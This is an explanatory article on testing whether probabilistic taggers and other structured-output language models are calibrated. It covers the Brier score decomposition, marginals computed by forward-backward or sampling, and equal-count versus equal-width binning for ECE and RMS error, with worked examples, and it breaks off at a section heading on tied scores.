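# Measuring the calibration of taggers and other structured-output language models by binning

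## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be calibrated?

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that gives every word in a text its grammatical class. This is difficult because many common words belong to more than one class. For example, "book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*). Many taggers therefore work with probabilities, and the output for a word can be "noun, 80%" instead of just "noun". A tagger is calibrated if 80% of the words to which it gives an 80% probability of being a noun really are nouns, and if the same match holds for every other probability it produces.

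Testing whether a tagger's probabilities are calibrated requires labelled data, which is text where people have already marked the correct tags. It also requires many words, because an 80% chance of being a noun is compatible with any single word being a noun or not. Suppose a tagger gave 1,000 words an 80% chance of being nouns. If the annotators marked about 800 of them as nouns, the 80% figure was calibrated; if they marked 650, it was too high.

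The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* calls a forecaster well calibrated if events given a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. DeGroot and Fienberg's *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) says users can accept such a forecaster's predictions "at face value". Nguyen and O'Connor's *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) applies the same test to taggers and other language-processing systems.

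### Pairs and label frequencies

Calibration can be defined using only yes-or-no events. For each event, the tester records a prediction-label pair (q, y), where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event was true in the labelled data and 0 if it was not. For example, if a model gives an 80% probability that a word is a noun, the pair is (0.8, 1) if the annotators labelled the word a noun and (0.8, 0) if they did not.

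The label frequency p(q) is the share of pairs with predicted probability q that have y = 1. A model is perfectly calibrated if p(q) = q for every q it outputs. It is overconfident where q is above p(q) and underconfident where q is below p(q).

p(q) is a frequency in a population of texts and, as Nguyen and O'Connor stress, has nothing to do with the probability model inside the tagger. The same tagger can therefore be calibrated on newspaper articles and badly miscalibrated on tweets. The definition also constrains only groups of words, not individual words. Of the words that a tagger gives an 80% probability of being nouns, half might clearly be nouns, while the other half are nouns only 60% of the time. The tagger is still calibrated on these words because the average is 80%, although a better tagger would have told the two halves apart.

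### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots label frequency on the vertical axis against predicted probability q on the horizontal axis. A test set seldom has many pairs with exactly the same q, so the tester first groups pairs with similar q into bins. Each bin becomes one point on the curve, with its average prediction as the horizontal position and its share of true events as the height.

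The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, since the events happened less often than predicted, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the difference between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

Many curves cross the diagonal. If a model's 5% events happen 15% of the time and its 95% events happen 85% of the time, its curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. The curve is too flat because the probabilities are too extreme at both ends. By the definitions above, this model is underconfident at the low end, although in everyday speech someone who gives 5% to something that happens 15% of the time is too sure that it won't happen. Taggers tend to make both errors together because the probabilities of all the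 possible tags for a word add up to one, so too much probability on the most likely tag leaves too little for the others.

The curve doesn't by itself show how often the model makes each prediction, so a point far off the diagonal may represent ten words or ten thousand. Nguyen and O'Connor put equal numbers of predictions into each bin partly for this reason. The positions of the points then show how the predictions are distributed, and clusters in the bottom-left and top-right corners indicate that the model separates true events from false ones well.

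### The Brier score and its two parts

That second quality, the ability to separate, has a place in the oldest score for probability forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to "hedge" by announcing something other than what they expected. The Brier score is the mean squared error of q against y over N pairs:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

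A lower Brier score is better, and a score of zero requires a forecast of 1 for everything that happens and 0 for everything that does not. The original version in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice the modern figure. Ten real rain forecasts in the paper score 0.19 on that scale. It rained three of the ten times, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

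The score splits into two parts, and the derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Fix one value of q and look only at the pairs that have it. A share p(q) of them has y = 1 and costs (1 − q)² each; the rest have y = 0 and cost q² each. The average cost in the group is

$$p(q)\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p(q))\,q^2 \;=\; q^2 - 2q\,p(q) + p(q)$$

Adding and subtracting p(q)² turns the right-hand side into

$$(q - p(q))^2 + p(q)\,(1-p(q))$$

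Averaging over all predictions, with each q weighted by how often the model makes it, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p(q))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(q)(1-p(q))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap between prediction and label frequency. Its square root, taken over the whole population, is the true calibration error in the form used by Nguyen and O'Connor and by Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. The refinement term is the average variance of the labels within groups that share a prediction. It is zero when every group is all true or all false, and its maximum is 0.25, when every group is an even mix. For an event with true probability p, the expected squared error of a prediction q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at q = p, so hedging away from the true probability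 increases the expected error.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, trace the split to Sanders in 1963, Murphy in 1972 and a 1983 paper by DeGroot and Fienberg. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, base it on the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which factors into how often each forecast occurs and how often the event follows it. Meteorologists also use a three-part version, which Murphy published in 1973 and Siegert proves briefly in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. It breaks refinement into "uncertainty", the variance of the labels in the whole test set, minus "resolution", the part of that variance which the forecasts account for. Separating the two is useful when events are rare. If a tag covers 1% of words, a model that outputs 0.01 for every word has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks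 very good only because the tag is rare.

For real taggers, the parts don't add up exactly to the Brier score of the original predictions. These predictions rarely repeat, so the tester has to group similar ones into bins and replace each with its bin's average. Siegert points out that the parts then add up to the Brier score of those averages.

### Two forecasters

Suppose an event happens half the time and a forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.5. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is zero, so the calibration is perfect. The label variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is also 0.25, and all of it comes from the refinement term. DeGroot and Fienberg call a forecaster who only repeats the base rate "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that rate.

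A bolder colleague forecasts 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The event happens 80% of the time when the forecast is 0.9 and 20% of the time when it is 0.1. Both forecasts are off by 0.1, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. The refinement term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.17. Although miscalibrated, these forecasts are much more useful than the more cautious forecaster's.

The colleague's fault is also easy to correct. Anyone who knew the two label frequencies could replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.2. The groups stay the same, so refinement does not change, and the calibration term drops to zero. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe the two parts as sorting and labelling, since refinement depends on which cases the forecaster groups together and calibration depends on the number attached to each group. They give the example of a forecaster who says 75%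 on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day, and so sorts the days perfectly but labels them with the wrong probabilities.

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Leans the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% (a coin toss) |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 80% |
| The same, relabelled 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.75 or 0.25, perfectly sorted | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 100% |

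The last forecaster has the worst calibration in the table and the best Brier score. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score, and not calibration alone, should decide who is an expert. They also base this conclusion on a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The guarantee requires seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, which is not possible for a tagger running over a fixed test set. However, a tagger can also achieve calibration by repeating base rates, without using the theorem.

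Calibration depends very little on the choice to square the errors. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated by the squared measure are calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if honest probabilities give the best score on average. Refinement depends more on the rule, and changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two calibrated forecasters. The theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic score, known in machine learning as cross-entropy, which is unbounded because the penalty is infinite when an event happens after a forecast of zero. Nguyen and O'Connor chose the squared measure with this in mind, suspecting that small estimation errors near zero would dominate the result under the logarithmic score.

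### Accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually grade a tagger by its accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly in its single best output. Accuracy depends on which tags are in that output, not on how much more probable they were than the alternatives. Imagine two taggers that choose identical tags for 1,000 words and get 970 right. One gave each chosen tag a probability of 0.97, the other 0.999. Their accuracy is the same, but the second tagger's probabilities imply one error and it made 30. Real taggers also have similar accuracies. Jurafsky and Martin put them at about 97% on standard English test collections, for both decades-old statistical models and the neural network BERT.

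The difference matters once someone uses more than the top answer. Nguyen and O'Connor consider systems that pass several candidate analyses to a later stage, each weighted by its probability. If the tagger is overconfident, the alternatives get almost no weight and the later stage gains little from them.

Calibration does not require accuracy. A tagger that gets 40% of its words wrong is calibrated on its chosen tags if it gives each of them a probability of 0.6. Kumar and colleagues describe an image classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half dogs and half cats. The equivalent tagger ignores the text and gives every word the same probabilities, which are calibrated because they match each tag's share of the language. Nguyen and O'Connor call perfect calibration "a more achievable goal" than perfect accuracy. In principle they are right, because a model can be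 calibrated by replacing each probability it outputs with the true frequency of the label at that probability, even if the model still makes many errors. But those frequencies can only be estimated from a finite test set.

### Four classic models

Much of the evidence on calibration in language processing concerns four older models. Naive Bayes models how often each word appears in texts with each label, assuming that the words are independent given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label from the words. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of the text and converts the total directly into a probability for the label, without modelling the words themselves.

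The other two models assign tags to sequences of words. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the tags as an unseen chain in which each tag depends on the one before it and each word depends only on its own tag. A conditional random field (CRF) uses weighted features to score a complete sequence of tags for the sentence, then divides that score by the total for all possible tag sequences to get a probability.

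*An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) presents the four models as two pairs, with the HMM related to the simplest kind of CRF as naive Bayes is to logistic regression. Naive Bayes and the HMM are generative models, which describe text and labels jointly, while logistic regression and the CRF are discriminative models, trained directly on the probability of the label given the text. None of the four is state of the art, and the August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, covers HMMs and naive Bayes in its appendices. The four are still convenient for studying calibration because the models in each pair differ in only one aspect of how they arrive at their probabilities. Unlike rain forecasts, the HMM and the CRF assign probabilities to whole sequences of tags, so getting a probability for a single word, such as "noun, 80%", takes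 a further calculation.

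## Which probability is tested when the output is a whole structure?

An HMM or a CRF divides its probability among all C^L complete taggings of a sentence, where C is the number of tags and L is the number of words. Nguyen and O'Connor tested both models on 1,382 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 47 tags. The sentences average 24 words and punctuation marks, so a typical one has 47²⁴ possible taggings, or about 10⁴⁰. Annotators mark one of them as correct. Nearly all the others have probabilities too small to check, because no test set is large enough to show whether something happens once in 10³⁰ cases. Few sentences occur twice, so we also can't measure how often a particular tagging of a sentence is correct.

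In *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020) describe the same obstacle and, like Nguyen and O'Connor, test parts of the output instead. Every word in the test set gives us yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the third word a noun?", and many of these questions have similar values of q.

### Marginal probabilities

Take the sentence "Time flies" and a tagger with only two tags, noun and verb. Suppose it gives the four possible taggings these probabilities:

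| "Time" | "flies" | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | verb | Time passes quickly | 0.50 |
| noun | noun | Flies of a kind called "time flies" | 0.30 |
| verb | noun | An order to measure how fast some flies go | 0.15 |
| verb | verb | None | 0.05 |

"Time" is a noun in the first two taggings, so its probability of being a noun is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. "Flies" is a verb in the first and last, which gives 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. These sums are marginal probabilities. The marginal probability of a tag a for word j adds up the probabilities of all complete taggings s that have a in that position, given the text x:

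$$P(s_j = a \mid x) = \sum_{s\,:\,s_j = a} P(s \mid x)$$

Multiplying the two marginals gives 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44, but the noun-verb tagging has a probability of 0.50 in the table. The product is wrong because the two tags depend on each other. "Flies" is a verb with probability 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 when "Time" is a noun, but only 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 when "Time" is a verb. Multiplying the marginal for "Time" as a noun by the matching conditional probability gives the correct value, 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50.

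A tester therefore has to specify which event q refers to. For "flies" as a verb, q could be 0.55 (regardless of how "Time" is tagged), 0.625 (given that "Time" is a noun) or 0.50 (the probability that "Time" is a noun and "flies" is a verb). *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes the same three quantities for labels that a language model generates token by token.

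If the annotators chose noun-verb, the sentence yields four prediction-label pairs for single tags: (0.80, 1), (0.20, 0), (0.55, 1) and (0.45, 0). A test of two-word tag combinations would instead use (0.50, 1), (0.30, 0), (0.15, 0) and (0.05, 0). Nguyen and O'Connor's single-word test has one pair for each of the 47 tags at each of 33,306 words, or about 1.57 million pairs.

### The forward-backward algorithm

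It is impossible to add up 10⁴⁰ taggings one at a time, but the forward-backward algorithm computes the exact sums quickly because each tag in an HMM or a simple CRF interacts directly only with its neighbours. Collins describes a version that covers both models in *The Forward-Backward Algorithm*. The score of a tagging is the product of one factor ψ per word, and each factor depends on the word's tag, the previous tag and the text. In an HMM, ψ is the probability of the tag given the previous tag, times the probability of the word given the tag. In a CRF, ψ is the exponential of a weighted sum of features.

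Suppose that the factor for "Time" is 2 as a noun and 1 as a verb. For "flies", it is 5 for a verb after a noun, 3 for a noun after either tag, and 1 for a verb after a verb. The four taggings then score 2 × 5 = 10, 2 × 3 = 6, 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 1 = 1. Dividing by the total of 20 gives the probabilities in the table. The algorithm finds the marginals without listing the taggings:

1. The forward pass calculates α(j, s), the total score of all taggings of the first j words that end in tag s. For "Time", α is 2 for noun and 1 for verb. For "flies", it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9 for noun and 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11 for verb.
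2. Adding the values for the last word gives the total score of all taggings, Z = 9 + 11 = 20.
3. The backward pass calculates β(j, s), the total score of all ways to finish the sentence when word j has tag s. For the last word nothing remains, so β is 1. For "Time", it is 3 + 5 = 8 for noun and 3 + 1 = 4 for verb.
4. The marginal is α × β / Z. "Time" is a noun with probability 2 × 8 / 20 = 0.80, and "flies" is a verb with probability 11 × 1 / 20 = 0.55.

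In general, the two passes are

$$\alpha(j,s)=\sum_{s'}\alpha(j-1,s')\,\psi(s',s,j), \qquad \beta(j,s)=\sum_{s'}\psi(s,s',j+1)\,\beta(j+1,s')$$

The method starts to reduce computation at the third word. The forward values there depend only on the totals 9 and 11, not on the four individual taggings included in them, and the same holds at every later word. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* gives the amount of computation per step as the square of the number of tags, so each pass over 24 words with 47 tags takes about 51,000 multiplications. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that a computer can run the passes in parallel because they don't use each other's results.

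The same quantities give the probability of two neighbouring tags a and b, which is α(j, a) × ψ(a, b, j+1) × β(j+1, b) / Z. For noun-verb this is 2 × 5 × 1 / 20 = 0.50. For longer stretches, such as a name of several words, Culotta and McCallum proposed a constrained version in 2004. It adds up the scores of only the taggings that agree with the chosen labels for the stretch, then divides by the total for all taggings. According to *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction* (2011), this gives the ordinary marginal for a single word and performed better on longer fields than an extension of the single-word method.

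The shortcut fails when each piece of output depends on everything before it, as in most systems that generate text. Reich and colleagues use forward-backward marginals for a CRF that finds names, but call the equivalent sum intractable for machine translation. When they train one translation model to imitate several others, they compare the probabilities of each word given the correct preceding words.

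### Sampling when the sum is impractical

If a model can draw complete outputs at random, another way to estimate q is to draw many and count how often the event occurs. Nguyen and O'Connor do this for coreference resolution, which means working out which noun phrases in a document refer to the same person or thing. They use the Berkeley coreference system, which Durrett and Klein published in 2013. For each noun phrase, or mention, the system assigns a probability to each earlier mention being its antecedent and to the mention starting a new entity. Mentions connected by a chain of antecedent links form a cluster.

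Suppose a text mentions "Maria", then "the doctor", then "she". The system links "she" to "the doctor" with probability 0.6 and directly to "Maria" with probability 0.3. It links "the doctor" to "Maria" with probability 0.5. "She" and "Maria" therefore end up in the same cluster with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, twice the probability of the direct link. The sum is easy to compute for three mentions, but 20 mentions allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of antecedents.

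Nguyen and O'Connor's procedure draws an antecedent for every mention from the model and forms the resulting clusters. It repeats this 1,000 times for each document, and q for two mentions is the fraction of samples that put them in the same cluster. This is valid because the antecedents determine the clusters, so sampling antecedents from the model also samples clusterings from it. The samples are also independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common alternative, makes each sample by altering the last one, which leaves doubt about whether the chain has run long enough. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of q is at most 0.016.

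On 404 news and other documents from the development section of a standard English collection, the method produced 4.3 million prediction-label pairs. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, estimated from bins, was below 1%, the lowest of any model in the paper. The system was still slightly overconfident at middle to high values of q. Most mentions in a document are unrelated, so many predictions are near zero, which lowers this kind of average. The test also covers only two mentions at a time, while the event counts that Nguyen and O'Connor later build from the samples can depend on long chains of links.

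Sampling also works for taggers. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* describes how to draw complete taggings by running the forward pass and then sampling tags from the last word back to the first. These samples can be used to estimate probabilities that aren't about one particular word, such as the probability that a sentence contains a verb. For "Time flies" that probability is 0.70, so about 700 of 1,000 sampled taggings would include a verb.

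Some models allow neither exact sums nor independent samples, so their users rely on approximate marginals. A calibration test of these marginals checks the model and the approximation together. If q is wrong, the error may come from the approximation rather than from what the model learned.

### Events of interest

*Calibrated Structured Prediction* (Kuleshov and Liang, 2015) extended the definition of calibration to cover all such questions. It defines an event as any set of possible outputs. For example, "the first word is a noun" is the set of all taggings that begin with a noun, and "this tagging is correct" is the set containing only that tagging. The user chooses the events of interest, I(x), for each input x. The model is calibrated if, among all of these events with predicted probability p, across all inputs, a fraction p cont ​ain the correct output.

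Their main example is a program that reads a handwritten word as "land". It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the whole word and 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to the letters. Multiplying the letter probabilities would give only 0.52 for the word.

The tested events can include either only the model's first choice or every possible label. Kuleshov and Liang check top-label calibration by testing only the letters in the model's best reading. Nguyen and O'Connor test marginal calibration by including all 47 tags for every word.

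Grouping different events can hide errors. Kuleshov and Liang imagine an output with two positions, where the first is 1 half the time and the second is always 1. A forecaster that gives each position a 75% chance of being 1 is perfectly calibrated over the two together, because the average of 50% and 100% is 75%. Yet it is off by 25 percentage points at each position. A tagger could make the same kind of error with common and rare tags, which is a reason to test tags separately as well as together.

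*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related definition for language models that answer questions in free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so the probability of the answer is the sum over all strings that express it. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate this sum by drawing 50 responses, sorting them by meaning and counting. With 50 samples, the standard error of the estimate can reach 0.07. Their definition works for any way of sorting responses into classes, and a model can be calibrated for one sorting but not another.

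### Jagannatha and Yu's experiments

Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, applied the framework to neural networks based on BERT. In the tagging experiment, the event was that the model's best tagging of a sentence was correct for every word. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Before correction, the ECE was 35.11% for BERT, 33.72% for BERT with a CRF on top, and 28.06% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

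These results are for models from 2020. BERT's ECE of 35 points applies to its probabilities for whole tag sequences, not for single words. More than 97% of individual tags were right, but only about 60% of sentences had no errors. At 60% accuracy, an ECE of 35 points would mean an average confidence of about 95% if the probabilities were too high throughout, or about 25% if they were too low throughout. Jagannatha and Yu do not report whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

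They trained a second model, called a forecaster, on held-out labelled sentences to correct the probabilities. Its inputs were the mean and spread of BERT's probability for a tagging over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, and the tagging's rank among BERT's best candidates. The second-best taggings were useful training examples because the best one was wrong for about 40% of sentences. The forecaster reduced BERT's ECE to 1.81%.

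The other experiments used spans, which are stretches of text that the model picks out as a name or as the answer to a question.

| Task and data | Event tested | ECE before correction | Lowest ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, *Wall Street Journal* | Whole sentence is right | 35.11% | 1.81% |
| Finding names, news (CoNLL 2003) | Span is right | 3.68% | 1.91% |
| Finding drugs and symptoms, health records (MADE 1.0) | Span is right | 5.59% | 2.12% |
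| Question answering, general (SQuAD 1.1) | Answer is right | 6.24% | 2.47% |
| Question answering, health records (EMRQA) | Answer is right | 6.10% | 1.98% |
| Question answering, health records (MADE 1.0) | Answer is right | 20.10% | 1.66% |
| The same, after training and correction on EMRQA | Answer is right | 18.70% | 11.67% |

The right-hand column shows the best result from several correction methods, so it somewhat overstates how well correction works. Correction may not be enough when the text comes from a new source. In the last row, the questions had the same form but the records came from elsewhere, and the corrected confidences were still too high.

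Before passing the probability of an L-word sentence to the forecaster, Jagannatha and Yu took its L-th root so that long sentences would not automatically get low scores. For a 24-word sentence, this turns a probability of 0.50 into a score of 0.97. The score may be useful as an input, but it isn't the probability that the sentence is correct, and comparing it with sentence accuracy would make a calibrated model look overconfident. The uncorrected figures in the table do not use the root.

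### Why calibration does not carry over

Small errors in single-word probabilities can become large over a sentence. Suppose a tagger gives every chosen tag a probability of 0.99 but is right 97% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The gap is two percentage points for one word, but it grows to about 30 points for a 24-word sentence, where the tagger's probability of getting every tag right is 0.99²⁴ = 0.79 and the true frequency is 0.97²⁴ = 0.48.

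Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for single words don't determine the probability that a whole sequence is correct. If two tags each have a calibrated probability of 0.8, both are right 80% of the time if their errors always coincide, but only 60% of the time if they never do. Multiplying the probabilities gives 64%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster. Kuleshov and Liang's handwriting model got 84% of letters right, so it would get about 25% of eight-letter words right if the errors were independent. It got 45% of them right.

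The same experiment shows that letter probabilities can be poor predictors of whether a whole word is right. Using the lowest letter probability in the word reduced the squared error only from 21.0 to 20.6 on the paper's scale. Using the word's length and whether it was in the dictionary reduced it to 4.2.

Comparisons between models can also change with the unit tested. In Nguyen and O'Connor's experiments, the CRF was better calibrated than the HMM on 39 of the 47 single tags, but the HMM was better on 29 of the 100 most frequent two-tag combinations. In *Multivariate Calibration is Performative*, Zalouk, Marx and colleagues ask for forecasts that are calibrated both for each part and for the parts jointly.

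*Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) tests one system on several units. After correction, the system's average ECE was 0.10 for relations, 0.23 for entities and 0.39 for event arguments, which are the participants in an event, such as the attacker in an attack. The system had no separate correction for events, but reusing the settings for entities and relations still lowered the ECE for event arguments from 0.51 to 0.39.

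## How are predictions sorted into bins?

Whichever events a tester chooses, the result is a list of prediction-label pairs in which few values of q repeat exactly.

Without bins, if every q is different, each group contains one pair, and its label frequency is that pair's label, 0 or 1. The calibration term (q − p(q))² becomes (q − y)², and the refinement term y(1 − y) is zero. The calibration term is then the whole Brier score, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. Even a perfectly calibrated tagger would look miscalibrated, because a word with an 80% probability of being a noun would count as an error of 0.2 if it was a noun and 0.8 if it wasn't.

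Binning avoids this by treating similar predictions as if they were the same. Nguyen and O'Connor describe it as a simple form of regression, the regressogram, which they trace to Tukey in 1961. It estimates the curve p(q) from points whose heights are all 0 or 1. It cuts the horizontal axis into intervals and draws a flat line across each one at the average height of its points. The estimate is crude because it jumps at every edge, and each interval's average ignores nearby points in the next interval. *V-ECE* (2026) interprets ECE in the same way and notes that the estimate depends on both the number and the placement of the bins.

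### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The simplest scheme divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. According to *h-calibration* (2025), equal-width bins with absolute gaps are still the most common set-up for ECE.

This works well if the predictions are spread evenly, but a tagger's predictions cluster near 0 and 1, because most of the 47 tags are nearly impossible for any given word and one is often nearly certain. Image classifiers have a similar problem near 1. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) notes that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

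With equal-width bins, the sparse bins in the middle have noisy label frequencies. For a bin of β pairs with label frequency p, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/β). If half the labels are true, this is 0.10 for 25 pairs and 0.016 for 1,000. For a given β, the error is largest when p is near 0.5, which is where equal-width bins tend to have the fewest pairs.

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of pairs, so they are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where predictions are sparse. Nguyen and O'Connor compare the two schemes on predictions of whether a word has the tag NN, for a singular noun. Equal-width bins produce curves with wide confidence intervals in places, both at a width of 0.02 and at 0.1. Bins of 1,000 predictions give small intervals throughout. The 33,306 words fill 33 of these bins, and the label frequency in each has a standard error of at most 0.5/√1000,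 or about 0.016.

Equal-count bins also depend only on the order of the predictions. If a correction method makes a tagger's probabilities less extreme without reordering them, each bin keeps the same words, so the results before and after correction are for the same groups. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) found a related benefit when using classifier scores to estimate how common a class is. When it systematically distorted the scores, equal-count bins were more robust than fixed ones.

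### Algorithm 1

Nguyen and O'Connor call their equal-count procedure "adaptive binning" and present it as Algorithm 1, which takes N prediction-label pairs and a target bin size β.

1. Sort the pairs by q, from lowest to highest.
2. Put the first β pairs in bin 1, the next β in bin 2, and so on. The pair in position k goes into bin ⌊(k − 1)/β⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. If the last bin has fewer than β pairs, merge it with the bin before it, if there is one.
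4. In each bin Bᵢ, average the predictions to get q̂ᵢ and the labels to get p̂ᵢ.
5. Square each gap between q̂ᵢ and p̂ᵢ, average the squares with weights by bin size, and take the square root.

The result is the RMS calibration error. With T bins, and nᵢ for the number of pairs in bin i, the formula is

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i}{N}\,(\hat q_i-\hat p_i)^2}$$

ECE uses the absolute gap and needs no square root:

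$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i}{N}\,\big|\hat q_i-\hat p_i\big|$$

Either formula works with either type of bin. The weights matter most for equal-width bins, which can hold very different numbers of pairs. In Algorithm 1, only the last bin can differ in size from the rest, and it holds at most 2β − 1 pairs.

For their main experiments, Nguyen and O'Connor set β to 5,000. Their 1,565,382 pairs for all single-word tags therefore make 313 bins, with 5,382 pairs in the last. The 33,306 pairs for one tag make only six bins, with 8,306 in the last. Because the pairs are in ascending order, this oversized bin always contains the highest predictions, so a curve for one tag has the least detail there.

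### A worked example

Suppose there are 14 pairs and β = 4. The predictions 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 all have label 0. The predictions 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, respectively. The last six are 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, and all have label 1 except 0.98, which has label 0.

Cutting after every fourth pair leaves two pairs at the end, 0.99 and 1.00. Two is fewer than β, so they join the previous bin, which then has six pairs.

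| Predictions in bin | Pairs | Average prediction | Label frequency | Gap | Pairs × absolute gap | Pairs × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 4 | 0.025 | 0 | +0.025 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 to 0.70 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0400 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.833 | +0.147 | 0.88 | 0.1291 |
| Total | 14 | | | | 1.38 | 0.1716 |

The ECE is 1.38/14 = 0.099, and the RMS error is √(0.1716/14) = 0.111.

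Ten equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.184 and an RMS error of 0.263 for the same pairs. The lowest four predictions still share a bin, as do the highest six, so these two bins contribute exactly what they did before. The whole difference comes from the middle four predictions, which now have a bin each:

| Prediction | Label | Gap | Absolute gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
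| 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 1.60 | 0.84 |

The other four equal-width bins are empty and contribute nothing. In the shared equal-count bin, the positive and negative gaps mostly cancelled, for an average of −0.10. In separate bins, these gaps add 1.60 to the absolute total instead of 0.40, and 0.84 to the squared total instead of 0.04. The prediction of 0.30 accounts for half of the new squared total of 0.9716.

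A bin with one pair gives almost no information about calibration. Its label frequency has to be 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.30 has a gap of either 0.30 or 0.70, even if events given that probability happen exactly 30% of the time. The figure of 0.111 may still be wrong, because the cancellation in the wide bin could be hiding real errors, and fourteen pairs are too few to tell whether it is.

### What squaring changes

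The RMS error squares the gaps, so large gaps have more influence on it than on the ECE. For the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only if every bin has the same absolute gap. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves the corresponding inequality for the true calibration error. In its example, a model predicts 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the rest, and the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. The average absolute gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the root-mean-square gap is about 0.114.

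The ECE and the RMS error differ more when the errors are concentrated. If 1% of predictions are off by 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the ECE is 0.005 but the RMS error is 0.05. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared version because extremely poor predictions tend to do more harm in applications. The squared version also corresponds to the calibration term of the Brier score. However, it magnifies chance gaps in sparse bins. In the worked example, the middle four predictions contribute 62% of the equal-width ECE but 86% of the squared total.

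Nixon and colleagues recommend squaring, partly because squared measures ranked models by calibration more consistently with other calibration measures. But their results are mixed. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.60 for squared measures and 0.43 for absolute ones, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST it was 0.19 for squared measures and 0.35 for absolute ones. Measures can also agree without any of them being close to the true calibration error.

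### Tied scores

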